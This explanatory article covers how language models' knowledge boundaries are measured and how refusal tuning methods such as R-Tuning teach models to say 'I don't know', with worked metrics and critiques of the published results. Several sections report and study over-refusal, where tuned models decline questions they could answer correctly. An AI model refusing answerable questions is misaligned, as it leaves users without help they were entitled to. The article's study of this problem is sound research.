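# Training language models to recognise what they do not know

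## What is a model's knowledge boundary, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of numerical parameters that its developers adjusted by training it on existing text. Those parameters store much of its factual knowledge, such as capitals, dates, the plots of novels and the side effects of common drugs. When a question falls outside that knowledge, the model usually still produces a fluent answer. A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from its own parameters and those it cannot. Researchers studying this boundary aim to build models that answer the questions they can and say "I don't know" to the rest.

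The errors at issue are usually called *hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in autumn. They call an error like this *extrinsic* because it contradicts the training data or the outside world. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the prompt, as when the same model counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The knowledge boundary concerns extrinsic errors, since counting letters doesn't require a stored fact.

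### How training produces a model that guesses

Developers build an assistant in stages. In *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, went on to mention the governor of Florida and an executive order, and eventually produced remarks on the Gregorian calendar.

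Falsehoods enter at this stage even if the text contains none, as Kalai and colleagues prove by turning the model into a classifier. Take all the plausible statements in some domain and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and check the labels on an even mixture of true statements and random errors. Write *err* for the probability that the model generates an error, and *err_iiv* for the share of statements that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

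err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pre-training tends to keep small. With birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text never mentions a birthday, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on it, err_iiv approaches one half, and the bound pushes the error rate towards one. A related result covers rare facts: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. None of this makes hallucination a law of nature. A program that outputs "I don't know" to everything never errs. It is simply a very bad model of language.

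The next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, continues the next-token training on a smaller collection of questions with written answers, so that the model learns to answer questions. Tülu 3 405B, which went through this and later stages, completes Lambert's prompt about 2006 with two sentences on Bush and his terms in office.

The later stages train on whole responses and on comparisons between them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to reproduce their choices. The reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_unchosen)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1; this is the form used in *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). If the preferred response scores two points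 higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its own responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as training directly on the preference pairs, with a loss much like that of supervised fine-tuning. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), DPO is more stable than PPO and needs less tuning, though carefully tuned PPO can outperform it.

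These stages could teach a model to guess. If every fine-tuning example pairs a question with a complete, definite answer, the model learns to answer this way whether or not its parameters hold the fact, and it never sees "I don't know" as a response to imitate. Preference training can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame this scoring for the persistence of hallucination.

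They also cite contrary evidence that preference training has reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Those topics appear often in the training text. Fabrication is worst for rare concepts, which *PhantomBench* (2026) calls a well-established finding, and an annotator who has never heard of the concept either would have trouble recognising the fabrication and marking it down.

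### Where the boundary lies

Whether a model "can answer correctly" may depend on how the question is worded. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its definition by representing a piece of knowledge k as the set Q_k of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A tester can only try a limited subset of these, Q̂_k. The model passes on a given pair if the probability it assigns to the correct answer, P(a|q), exceeds a threshold ε. This definition gives four types of knowledge, shown in the table with invented examples.

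| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | P(a\|q) > ε for every pair in Q̂_k | The capital of France |
| Prompt-sensitive known | P(a\|q) > ε for some pair in Q_k, but P(a\|q) < ε for some pair in Q̂_k | A treaty's date, which the model gives for "In what year did they sign it?" but not for "How old is it?" |
| Model-specific unknown | P(a\|q) < ε for every pair in Q_k, though people know the answer | A little-known academic's birthday |
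| Model-agnostic unknown | Q_k is empty: nobody knows the answer | Next year's lottery numbers |

Li and colleagues define three nested boundaries. The *outward* boundary includes what the model gets right in every wording someone has tried. The wider *parametric* boundary includes whatever at least one wording can elicit. The *universal* boundary includes everything that people know. The earlier *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) also counts knowledge as inside the boundary if a single wording elicits it.

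One correct answer shows that a model's parameters hold a fact, but no finite number of failures proves that the fact is absent, since another wording of the question might work. Experimenters can therefore only estimate the parametric boundary, and they mostly use a cruder measure. *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026) observes that existing studies use only two classes. In practice, a question is *known* if the model gets it right often enough when an experimenter samples its answers, and *unknown* otherwise.

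Models also decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, use "abstention" for any case of declining to answer and analyse it from three angles: whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident enough in its response, and whether answering would be consistent with human values. In their scheme, a system should decline outright if it scores zero on any of these.

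Here *refusal* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and *safety refusal* means declining a harmful request. A model may know how to make a poison and still decline to explain it. Software that detects refusals by matching key phrases such as "I can't" can confuse the two. Unknown questions, which a particular model can't answer but a larger one may find easy, also need to be separated from questions that nobody can answer. The latter are the same for every model, so a system could learn to recognise them from their subject or wording without any information about its own gaps.

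### Scoring a model that may refuse

When a model is allowed to refuse, each question has six possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical test might have 100 questions, of which the model knows the answers to 60.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 48 | 4 | 8 | 60 |
| Unknown questions | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| All | 50 | 18 | 32 | 100 |

The two correct answers to unknown questions are lucky guesses. The four wrong answers to known questions are slips, which happen because a model's output varies between samples.

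Xu and colleagues define four measures, which can be calculated from the bottom row. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, 50/100 or 50%. The *answer rate* is the share it answers, correctly or not, 68%. *Precision* is the share of its answers that are correct, 50/68 or about 74%. *Truthfulness* is the share of all questions it answers correctly or refuses, (50 + 32)/100 or 82%.

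For comparison, the same model got 60 questions right and 40 wrong before it was taught to refuse, and a third model refuses everything.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Answer rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Refuses 32 questions | 50% | 74% | 68% | 82% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | undefined | 0% | 100% |

The model in the last row has perfect truthfulness but is useless, so any report that a method raised truthfulness also needs to give the accuracy or the answer rate. In the middle row, the refusals removed 22 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which can't be determined from a metric alone.

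All four measures ignore the split between known and unknown questions, so the six cells are needed to show whether a model refused the right ones. *Over-refusal* means refusing a question that the model could have answered correctly, and here the rate is 8 out of 60 known questions, or 13%. Wen and colleagues list further measures that treat refusal as a detection task. Of the 32 refusals, 24 were justified, which gives a refusal precision of 75%. Wen and colleagues count every answer to an unknown question as a mistake, even a correct guess, so the model should have refused 44 times (the 40 unknown questions and the four slips). It did so 24 times, which gives a refusal recall of 55%. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.63 here, is the *abstain F1*, a common single-number score in this literature.

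### Signals that locate the boundary

All of this requires a way to tell known questions from unknown ones. The most direct way is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and mark the answers against a key. *ECKGBench* (2025), an e-commerce benchmark, sorts questions this way into well known, somewhat known and unknown. Marking takes a lot of work where no key exists, and lucky guesses can inflate the result. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers from that range at random.

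Without an answer key, an experimenter can sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. If a model gives seven different birthdays for one person in ten attempts, that suggests it is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of guessing, because a model that has learned a common error will repeat it every time.

Other signals come from a single answer. One is the model's token probabilities, averaged over the answer or summarised as entropy (a measure of how widely the probability spreads). Developers of proprietary models often do not expose these probabilities, which also depend on wording as well as content. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of a single answer between them. Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. Wen and colleagues cite several studies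 in which stated confidence was too high, but Li and colleagues cite one in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. A small classifier can also read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

*Calibration* means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Good calibration is not enough for deciding when to refuse. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which questions to refuse. That requires discrimination,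 which researchers usually measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

The early evidence that models carry such a signal comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). This Anthropic study tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. They did worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

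In the more ambitious experiment, researchers trained a model to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, they entered the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". On trivia questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864.

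On other kinds of question, the predictor trained only on trivia scored 0.928 for arithmetic, but 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for school mathematics problems and 0.606 for predicting the last word of a story passage. Training on all of these except the school problems raised the score on the story task to 0.853 and on the school problems to 0.752. The predictor's confidence on new tasks was often badly calibrated, usually too low.

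The predictor may also be learning which questions are hard for anybody, rather than what the model itself knows. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection themselves and compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. They also found that their model's calibration appeared very poor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A single adjustment that flattened its output probabilities largely repaired the calibration on three tests, so the training had distorted the signal without destroying it.

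A model may not use the signal it has about what it knows. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found that activations encode whether an entity falls inside a model's knowledge boundary. But when generating text about unknown entities, the models still overwhelmingly preferred specific claims to safe general ones, even when the researchers offered correct general alternatives.

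### How far the signals agree

If these signals all measured one boundary, they should identify roughly the same questions, and a typing error should not change which ones. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested both expectations in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?* They compared six methods of detecting unknown questions: token probability, stated confidence, a classifier on activations, an added "none of the above" option, asking the model whether it needs more information, and asking it to judge its own answer. They tested six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 test questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They then altered the prompts by inserting spaces, shuffling the answer options, adding typing errors or putting one simple solved example in front.

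Their main measure of stability compares the questions a method accepts as known before and after the change, and does the same for those it rejects as unknown. For each group, they divide the overlap by the union, then take the harmonic mean of the two ratios. The measure is strict. If a method rejects ten of 100 questions before the change and ten after it, with five in common, it makes the same decision on 90 questions but scores only 0.49, because the two sets of rejected questions overlap so little. The scores for Mistral-7B on MMLU were as follows.

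| Method | Spaces | Shuffled options | Typing errors | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| "None of the above" | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Needs more information | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Judges own answer | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

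Even token probability, at 0.97, was less consistent than that figure suggests. It accepted nearly the same questions with and without the solved example, but the model's answer changed on about a third of those questions.

Zhao and colleagues measured the raw share of questions on which two methods made the same decision. For Mistral-7B, stated confidence and "none of the above" agreed on 54% of MMLU questions but only 7% of HellaSwag questions. Agreement was far higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at between 79% and 94% for every pair among five of the methods, although the model's judgement of its own answers agreed with the rest only about half the time. High agreement should be read with some caution, because two methods that accept almost everything will almost always agree.

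Part of the problem comes from the thresholds rather than the signals. Several methods need a threshold, and the standard procedure sometimes chose unreasonable ones, such as 0.98, which rejects nearly every question, or 0.01, which accepts nearly all. On HellaSwag, resetting these thresholds to 0.5 raised the stability of stated confidence under shuffled options from 0.05 to 0.48, a large improvement that still leaves the method far from stable. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, leaves out step-by-step reasoning, and does not test agreement among sampled answers.

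Abstain F1, the usual score, would have missed most of this. When Mistral-7B judged its own answers on MMLU, abstain F1 was 0.50 on the original prompts and averaged 0.50 over the prompts with added spaces, shuffled options or typing errors, although stability was only 0.46 when the options were shuffled. The method found unknown questions about as well as before, but it flagged different ones. Marking sampled answers against an answer key avoids some of this problem, but it still tests the model on only one wording of each question. A training set that relies on any of these signals to label questions as known or unknown will contain some wrong labels.

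## How does refusal tuning teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Refusal tuning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on altered data. Developers find the training questions the model gets wrong, then rewrite the text for those questions to include a refusal or an expression of doubt. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), a widely used version, is based on the view that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pre-training, so fine-tuning it on facts it never stored teaches it to guess.

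### The R-Tuning procedure

The method needs a pre-trained model and a set of questions with correct answers. The model answers each question once. If the first few tokens of its output contain the correct answer, the question goes into the *certain* set. Otherwise, it goes into the *uncertain* set. On multiple-choice questions, the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

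Zhang and colleagues then write a training text for every question in both sets. Each text gives the correct answer, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" It ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. The table uses two example questions from the paper, on the assumption that both were in the training set and that the pre-trained model guessed New York for the second.

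| | Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Where was Blaine Willenborg born? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's one attempt | Jakarta | New York |
| Correct answer | Jakarta | Miami |
| Set | Certain | Uncertain |
| Training text (padding) | Jakarta, the check, "I am sure" | Miami, the check, "I am unsure" |
| Training text (replacement) | Jakarta | "It is not known" |

Fine-tuning minimises the usual next-token loss,

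L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

but only the tokens of the answer and of the expression of certainty count towards it. The question serves as context, since nobody wants to teach the model to write questions. Suppose that the model at first gives "unsure" a probability of 0.25 at the end of the Willenborg text. That token adds −ln 0.25, or 1.39, to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

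At test time, the model writes an answer, the software adds a check on the model's certainty followed by the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. The confidence score is a weighted combination of the probability of the answer and the probability of the expression of certainty. R-Tuning in its main form therefore answers every question and attaches a confidence score, and a developer has to choose the score below which to withhold an answer.

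Both sets of training examples contain the correct answers, so "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer. The model can therefore learn to express doubt only from which questions it used to get wrong, not from mistakes in the answers it is trained on.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B (the numbers give billions of parameters). These 2023 models, like the others in this section, have long been superseded. Some of the questions came from ParaRel, which covers simple facts such as a person's citizenship. The researchers trained the models on 5,575 questions from 15 of ParaRel's 31 domains. They tested them on 5,584 other questions from the same domains (the in-domain test) and 13,974 from the remaining 16 (the out-of-distribution test). They split the academic subjects of MMLU in a similar way and trained on 2,448 questions.

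When the model attempts each question only once, some of the labels depend on luck. Before tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B got 21% of the in-domain MMLU test questions right, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Its certain set for MMLU must therefore have consisted largely of lucky guesses.

### Appending doubt or replacing the answer

Zhang and colleagues call their main approach *padding*, because it adds the expression of certainty after the answer. In an appendix they compare it with *replacement*, which replaces the correct answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 stock phrases. Some later papers use the name R-tuning for replacement. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, applies it under that name to models that read retrieved documents.

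When asked where Willenborg was born, a model given replacement training answered "It is not known", while an ordinarily tuned model answered "New York". When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the replacement model answered "It is impossible to know", although he died in Paris. Several of the 16 replacement phrases claim that nobody has the answer, so a model that uses them when only the model lacks the answer replaces one false statement with another. "I'm not sure" was also on the list and would have been true.

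Zhang and colleagues prefer padding because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from, and because it produces only answers or refusals, which can't be ranked by confidence. But keeping those answers carries a risk. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on correct answers to trivia questions, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known. On 1,000 separate questions that the model had been answering correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%. When they instead trained it on refusals in place of the answers it didn't know, accuracy on the same questions was 95.9%. Neither group tested whether adding "I am unsure" prevents this loss of accuracy.

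The paper's charts, in which replacement looks very effective, compare its accuracy on only the questions the model answered with other models' accuracy on all questions. For LLaMA-13B on in-domain ParaRel questions, the figures are 87.1% with replacement and 66.5% with ordinary tuning. The first figure is precision, which a model can raise by skipping hard questions. The paper also reports that the model answered 44% of the questions, which is enough to work out its results per 100 questions.

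| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel in-domain | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 41.5 | 58.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary tuning | 66.5 | 33.5 | 0 |
| Replacement | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |

Compared with ordinary tuning, replacement training produced about 28 fewer wrong answers and about 28 fewer correct ones. By the same calculation, it did much worse on MMLU. After replacement training, LLaMA-7B answered under 10% of the in-domain questions and got under half of those right. That is about four correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 33 after ordinary tuning.

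Zhang and colleagues include one comparison of the two models on the same questions. They ran the pre-trained LLaMA-13B on only the ParaRel questions that the replacement model had chosen to answer, and it got 78.5% right. About 37 points of the rise from 41.5% to 87.1% therefore came from choosing which questions to answer, and about nine from answering them better.

They also tried a compromise that computes two losses for each question, one for the correct answer and one for "unknown", and trains on whichever is smaller. This moves the model towards the response it is already closer to. On out-of-distribution ParaRel questions, the compromise raised LLaMA-13B's answer rate from 30% to 56% but cut its precision from 76% to 60%. Per 100 questions, that means 34 correct answers instead of 23, and 22 wrong ones instead of 7.

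### Average precision and the main results

The padded version answers everything, so Zhang and colleagues score how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They use *average precision* (AP), a measure from object detection. It ranks the answers from most to least confident. P(k) is the share of the top k answers that are correct, and R(k) is the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top k. In its usual form,

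AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k−1)] · P(k)

where the sum runs over every rank k. Since R increases only when a correct answer appears, AP is the average of P(k) over the ranks that hold correct answers. Take four answers, three of them correct. If the wrong one is third, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If the model is most confident in the wrong one, AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64.

Ranking a model's answers in random order gives an AP roughly equal to its accuracy, so AP can rise because the model gets more questions right, even if it is no better at telling which answers are right. The table below compares R-Tuning with ordinary tuning on the same questions. Each cell gives AP as a percentage, with R-Tuning first.

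| Test | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, out-of-distribution | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, out-of-distribution | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning scores higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but most of the gains are small. On in-domain ParaRel questions, the gains are under half a point at every model size, and on out-of-distribution ParaRel questions, LLaMA-7B loses 3.5 points with R-Tuning. OpenLLaMA-3B scores about 25 on MMLU with either method, which is what guesses in random order would score.

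The only large gains are at 13 billion parameters, where R-Tuning beats ordinary tuning by 17 points on in-domain MMLU, 13 on out-of-distribution ParaRel and ten on out-of-distribution MMLU. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. In two of these three cases, though, much of the gap arises because ordinary tuning did worse at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. On out-of-distribution ParaRel, LLaMA-13B with R-Tuning scores slightly below LLaMA-7B with ordinary tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary tuning left the larger model's confidence miscalibrated. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so a single bad training run could also explain the drop.

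### Sorting questions without an answer key

A variant called R-Tuning-U sorts the training questions by how much the model's answers vary. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that allows some randomness. The uncertainty of a question is the entropy of the answers,

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the fraction of the ten attempts that gave answer a. If all ten attempts give Jakarta, u is zero. If five give New York, three give Miami and two give Chicago, u is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", and the rest get "I am sure".

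The sorting needs no answer key, but the training text for both halves still contains the correct answers. The even split is also arbitrary. If the model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, at least 30% of all questions will get the wrong label. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times out of ten, the entropy is only 0.33, so that question may well be labelled "sure".

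Despite this, R-Tuning-U scored a higher AP than R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons, though in only two of the six on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues then compared R-Tuning-U with a more obvious use of the same signal. They tuned the model in the ordinary way, sampled ten answers to each test question, and took the most common one, using its share of the ten as the confidence. R-Tuning-U did better and was better calibrated in all 12 comparisons. On in-domain ParaRel questions at 13 billion parameters, its expected calibration error was 0.064, against 0.228 for sampling. It also needs no repeated sampling after training.

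The researchers found this surprising, because sampling measures uncertainty on the test question itself. They tentatively suggest that training a model to predict its own certainty alters its internal activations in a way that also helps it answer easy questions. But the result is also partly due to sampling being a weak baseline. Ten samples allow at most ten levels of confidence, so many answers tie and the ranking is coarse. In eight of the 12 settings, the ordinarily tuned model already had a higher AP with a single probability per answer than with ten samples.

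### Other rules for the same questions

Two other groups published refusal tuning methods within about two months of R-Tuning. They were Yang and colleagues, and Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), who call their training sets "Idk" (I don't know) datasets in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* Both groups used replacement and sampled ten answers to each training question, but their rules set very different cutoffs between known and unknown. The table shows how each rule treats a question that the model answers correctly in three of ten attempts.

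| Rule | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning: one attempt decides | The answer, with "sure" or "unsure" depending on that attempt |
| Yang and colleagues, Absolute: known if at least one attempt in ten is correct | The answer |
| Yang and colleagues, Multisample: every attempt becomes an example | Three answers and seven refusals |
| Cheng and colleagues: known only if all ten attempts are correct | A refusal |

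Yang and colleagues found that the choice of rule affects how often the model refuses. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the same 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, under each of their rules. Their *prudence score* is the share of test questions the tuned model refused, out of those that neither it nor the original model answered correctly. Their *over-conservativeness score* is the share it refused out of those the original model got right. On TriviaQA, Absolute scored 48% for prudence and 10% for over-conservativeness, and Multisample scored 68% and 16%. The difference was larger on 1,000 questions about scientific literature from 2023, which they designed so that the model could not know the answers. The model trained with Absolute refused 34% of these, and the one trained with Multisample refused 86%.

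A version of Absolute that starts each known answer with a phrase about confidence, such as "I'm absolutely certain", based on how many of the ten attempts were correct, did nearly as well as Multisample. It refused 80% of the questions about recent science and kept accuracy on TriviaQA at 73.3%, against 73.7% for the original model. Including the model's reliability on each question in the training data seems to help, and a plain division into known and unknown omits that information.

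Cheng and colleagues worked with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Under their strict rule, 55% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as unknown. Their main score is the share of questions the model either answers correctly or is justified in refusing. This is stricter than truthfulness, which counts every refusal as a success. Prompting the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know gave a score of 66.9%. Refusal tuning raised this to 74.8%, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 37.4% to 28.6%.

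Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only responses to imitate, so it never sees an unnecessary refusal marked as a mistake. Cheng and colleagues supplied such examples through DPO. They trained the model to prefer the correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. The score rose to 77.9% and the share of correct answers recovered to 39.3%. But on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries not used in training, DPO scored lower than plain refusal tuning (66.5% against 69.9%), because DPO had taught the model to answer more often and these questions were harder.

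### Is refusal a general skill?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill", an ability that is not tied to a particular task and that a model can carry to new ones. Their main evidence comes from training models on a mix of five datasets and testing them on those five and a sixth, HaluEval, which was not used in training. The added training sets were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and WiCE and FEVER, which ask whether a passage supports a claim. Each cell again gives AP, with R-Tuning first and ordinary tuning second.

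| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 77.45 / 77.91 | 77.69 / 72.67 |
| MMLU | 54.19 / 63.88 | 73.81 / 74.95 |
| WiCE | 55.02 / 65.47 | 71.12 / 67.17 |
| HotpotQA | 57.57 / 41.92 | 57.99 / 44.76 |
| FEVER | 93.30 / 88.24 | 95.23 / 94.99 |
| HaluEval (unseen) | 77.17 / 76.22 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

The paper describes R-Tuning as consistently better, which is true of the averages. For LLaMA-7B, the average over the five training datasets is 67.51 with R-Tuning and 67.48 without. R-Tuning scores lower on three of the five, and only its gain on HotpotQA keeps its average from falling behind. The results for LLaMA-13B are better, with R-Tuning scoring lower in one of six comparisons.

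HaluEval is also a poor test of transfer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) drew its question-answering part at random from the HotpotQA training set, and Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 of their own training questions at random from the same set. If the two draws were independent and nobody removed duplicates, about 1,000 of HaluEval's 10,000 "unseen" questions were in the training mix. In HotpotQA, WiCE, FEVER and HaluEval, the model also gets a passage to read with each question. Its doubt is therefore mostly about whether it has understood the passage, and is weak evidence of which facts its parameters hold.

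R-Tuning's most striking results are on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented creature called a Leogoteo lives. On three sets of these questions, LLaMA-13B refused between 96% and 98% after R-Tuning and between 2% and 12% after ordinary tuning, even though the ordinarily tuned model's prompt included the option to refuse. But a model that refused every question would score 100%. One of the sets, SelfAware, also contains 2,337 answerable questions, which would have shown whether the model could tell the two kinds apart, but Zhang and colleagues left them out. A model can also recognise that a question has no answer without being able to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

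The same worry applies to the training labels. Zhang and colleagues gave their certain and uncertain questions to a different model, GPT-3.5, and found that its answers usually varied more on the uncertain ones. On the ParaRel questions they had sorted with LLaMA-13B, the average entropy of GPT-3.5's answers was 0.74 for the uncertain set and 0.44 for the certain set. They present this as a sign that the sorting works, but the same result would appear if the model were learning which questions are hard for anybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection about their own predictor.

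Cheng and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by training their Llama model on refusal labels from two other models of similar size, Mistral and Baichuan. Its score fell from 74.8% with its own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's, which suggests that a model's own labels carry information about that model. However, the borrowed datasets contained more refusals, and much of the effect was that the model refused more often, whether or not it knew the answer. It refused 84% of unknown questions and 43% of known ones with its own labels, compared with 97% and 81% with Baichuan's. A fair test would need borrowed labels with the same share of refusals.

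Later experiments mostly suggest that refusal tuning does not teach a general skill. Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly in their tests. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, so its refusals depended on the instruction.

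Other training can also interfere. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used refusal tuning to train models on knowledge refusals and safety refusals in sequence. Models trained on knowledge refusals first kept their general abilities and still refused in both situations. The reverse order substantially reduced general ability and the correctness of answers.

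*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of what refusal tuning can pick up. The researchers divided the factual errors of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning that the model was relying on something it had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the city often appears near his name. If the change was smaller, they called the error *unassociated*, as when a model picks a city for somebody it knows nothing about.

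They then trained the model to refuse one group of errors while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones, whose internal activations largely overlap with those of correct answers. On this evidence, refusal tuning mainly teaches a model to react to unfamiliar subjects, which is useful but falls well short of recognising when it is wrong. Associated errors were rare for obscure subjects, but for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, they made up 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers and about three in ten of its mistakes.

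## Why do refusal-tuned models refuse questions they could answer?

After refusal tuning, Cheng and colleagues' Llama 2 model gave over a third fewer correct answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that its accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. They trace the loss to faults in the training labels and propose CRaFT, a method for choosing better examples. Badly chosen rewards can also make a model overcautious, but supervised tuning, which uses no rewards, has the same problem.

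A refusal hides the answer the model would have given, so a tester needs another way to get it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a two-pass test. The first prompt allows the model to decline questions, and the second instructs it to answer the ones it declined. If it then answers correctly, the refusal was probably unnecessary.

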